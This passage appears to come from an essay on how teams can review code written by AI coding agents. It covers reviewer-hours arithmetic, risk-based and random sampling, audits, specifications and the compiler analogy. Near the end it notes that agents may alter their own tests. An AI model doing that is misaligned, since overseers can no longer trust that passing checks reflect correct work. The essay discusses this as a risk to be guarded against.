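reviewers = changes per day × minutes per change / (60 × hours of review per person per day)

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork team merged 1,211 pull requests on one day. At an assumed 15 minutes each, reading them would take about 303 hours. If each reviewer can concentrate for five hours a day, the team would need 61 reviewers to keep up with the output of nine engineers. Even at five minutes per pull request, it would need 21.

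Smaller teams face the same problem. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a study in which one developer's weekly commits grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after the switch to coding agents. At 300 lines an hour, reading 15,000 lines takes 50 hours.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading a colleague's code would now need eight. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in a personal estimate that others at METR dispute, calculates that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output if the quality and wordiness of the code stayed the same. But reviewers still have to read any extra lines that come from wordier code.

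Teams can hire more reviewers, slow the agents down or read less. Most of the company projects with published accounts chose to read less. How many more faults they miss as a result depends on which changes people still read. The next table assumes that agents make 1,000 changes a week, 20 of which contain a serious fault, and that a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each change and finds 70% of the faults in what they read.

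| What people read | Hours per week | Serious faults found |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 changes | 250 | 14 |
| 100 changes chosen at random | 25 | 1 or 2 |
| The 100 riskiest changes, if they contain half the faults | 25 | 7 |

Choosing which changes to review by risk finds far more faults than choosing at random for the same effort, provided the team can tell which changes are risky. This can be difficult, since swapping the search tool's parser, for example, would have looked like routine tidying. A random sample catches few individual faults, but it is a good way to estimate how common they are, including in changes that everyone considered safe. If 3% of all changes were faulty, reviewers who missed nothing would find no faults in a random sample of 100 only about 5% of the time. A team can use such samples to decide whether to trust its automatic checks.

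People who read every change can still miss problems. In the search tool, the Go and Java changes were each correct when read alone but clashed after the merge. An audit, in which people examine how the parts of the finished program work together, is more likely to catch such a clash. Audits are also good for finding problems that build up slowly, such as three packages that do the same job. But they usually happen after the release, when the tool may already have damaged somebody's files.

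People can also spend their time earlier, on specifications. If ten specifications cover the week's 1,000 changes and each takes five hours to write and check, the total is 50 hours, or three minutes per change. Experienced developers seem to be moving this way. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites research in which such developers controlled agents mainly by prompting them, approving their plans and checking their results. But a specification covers only what its writers thought of, so a team that relied on specifications alone would miss the decisions that nobody knew they were making.

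### Whether people need to read code at all

Ewerlöf attributes the slogan "coding is solved" to companies that sell the use of AI models. The history of compilers provides a stronger argument for the claim than their marketing does. In the 1950s, the programming language FORTRAN replaced much handwritten machine code with automatic translation, and today almost nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces. People trust compilers because of long experience and thorough testing. If agents earn the same trust, people could also stop reading code in today's programming languages and leave it to machines.

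Some projects already go without full human review. Nobody had to read the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because Lean checked every step. Developers at GitHub and OpenAI did not read all the code their agents wrote. Even Ewerlöf makes exceptions for low-risk software.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* gives three reasons why agents are not compilers: they guess what a vague request means, they act in environments that change as they work, and they may alter their own tests. A compiler's input is a program in a language with exact rules, so an engineer can test whether the output does the same thing as the program. A plain-language request such as "Remove comparisons of a value with itself" has no such rules.

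The comparison with compilers therefore fits some kinds of software better than others. It is strongest where a complete description of the right behaviour exists and the agent can't change the check on its work, as with Bun's move to another language. It is weaker for a new booking system, and reading the code may not help much there either, because a manager can't learn from it whether bookings should belong to teams. In a hospital's dosing software, where a fault can harm a patient before anyone notices, Ewerlöf's case for people who understand the code is hard to dismiss. But those people have to stay in practice, so the hospital will have to pay them for hours of work that an agent could have done faster.
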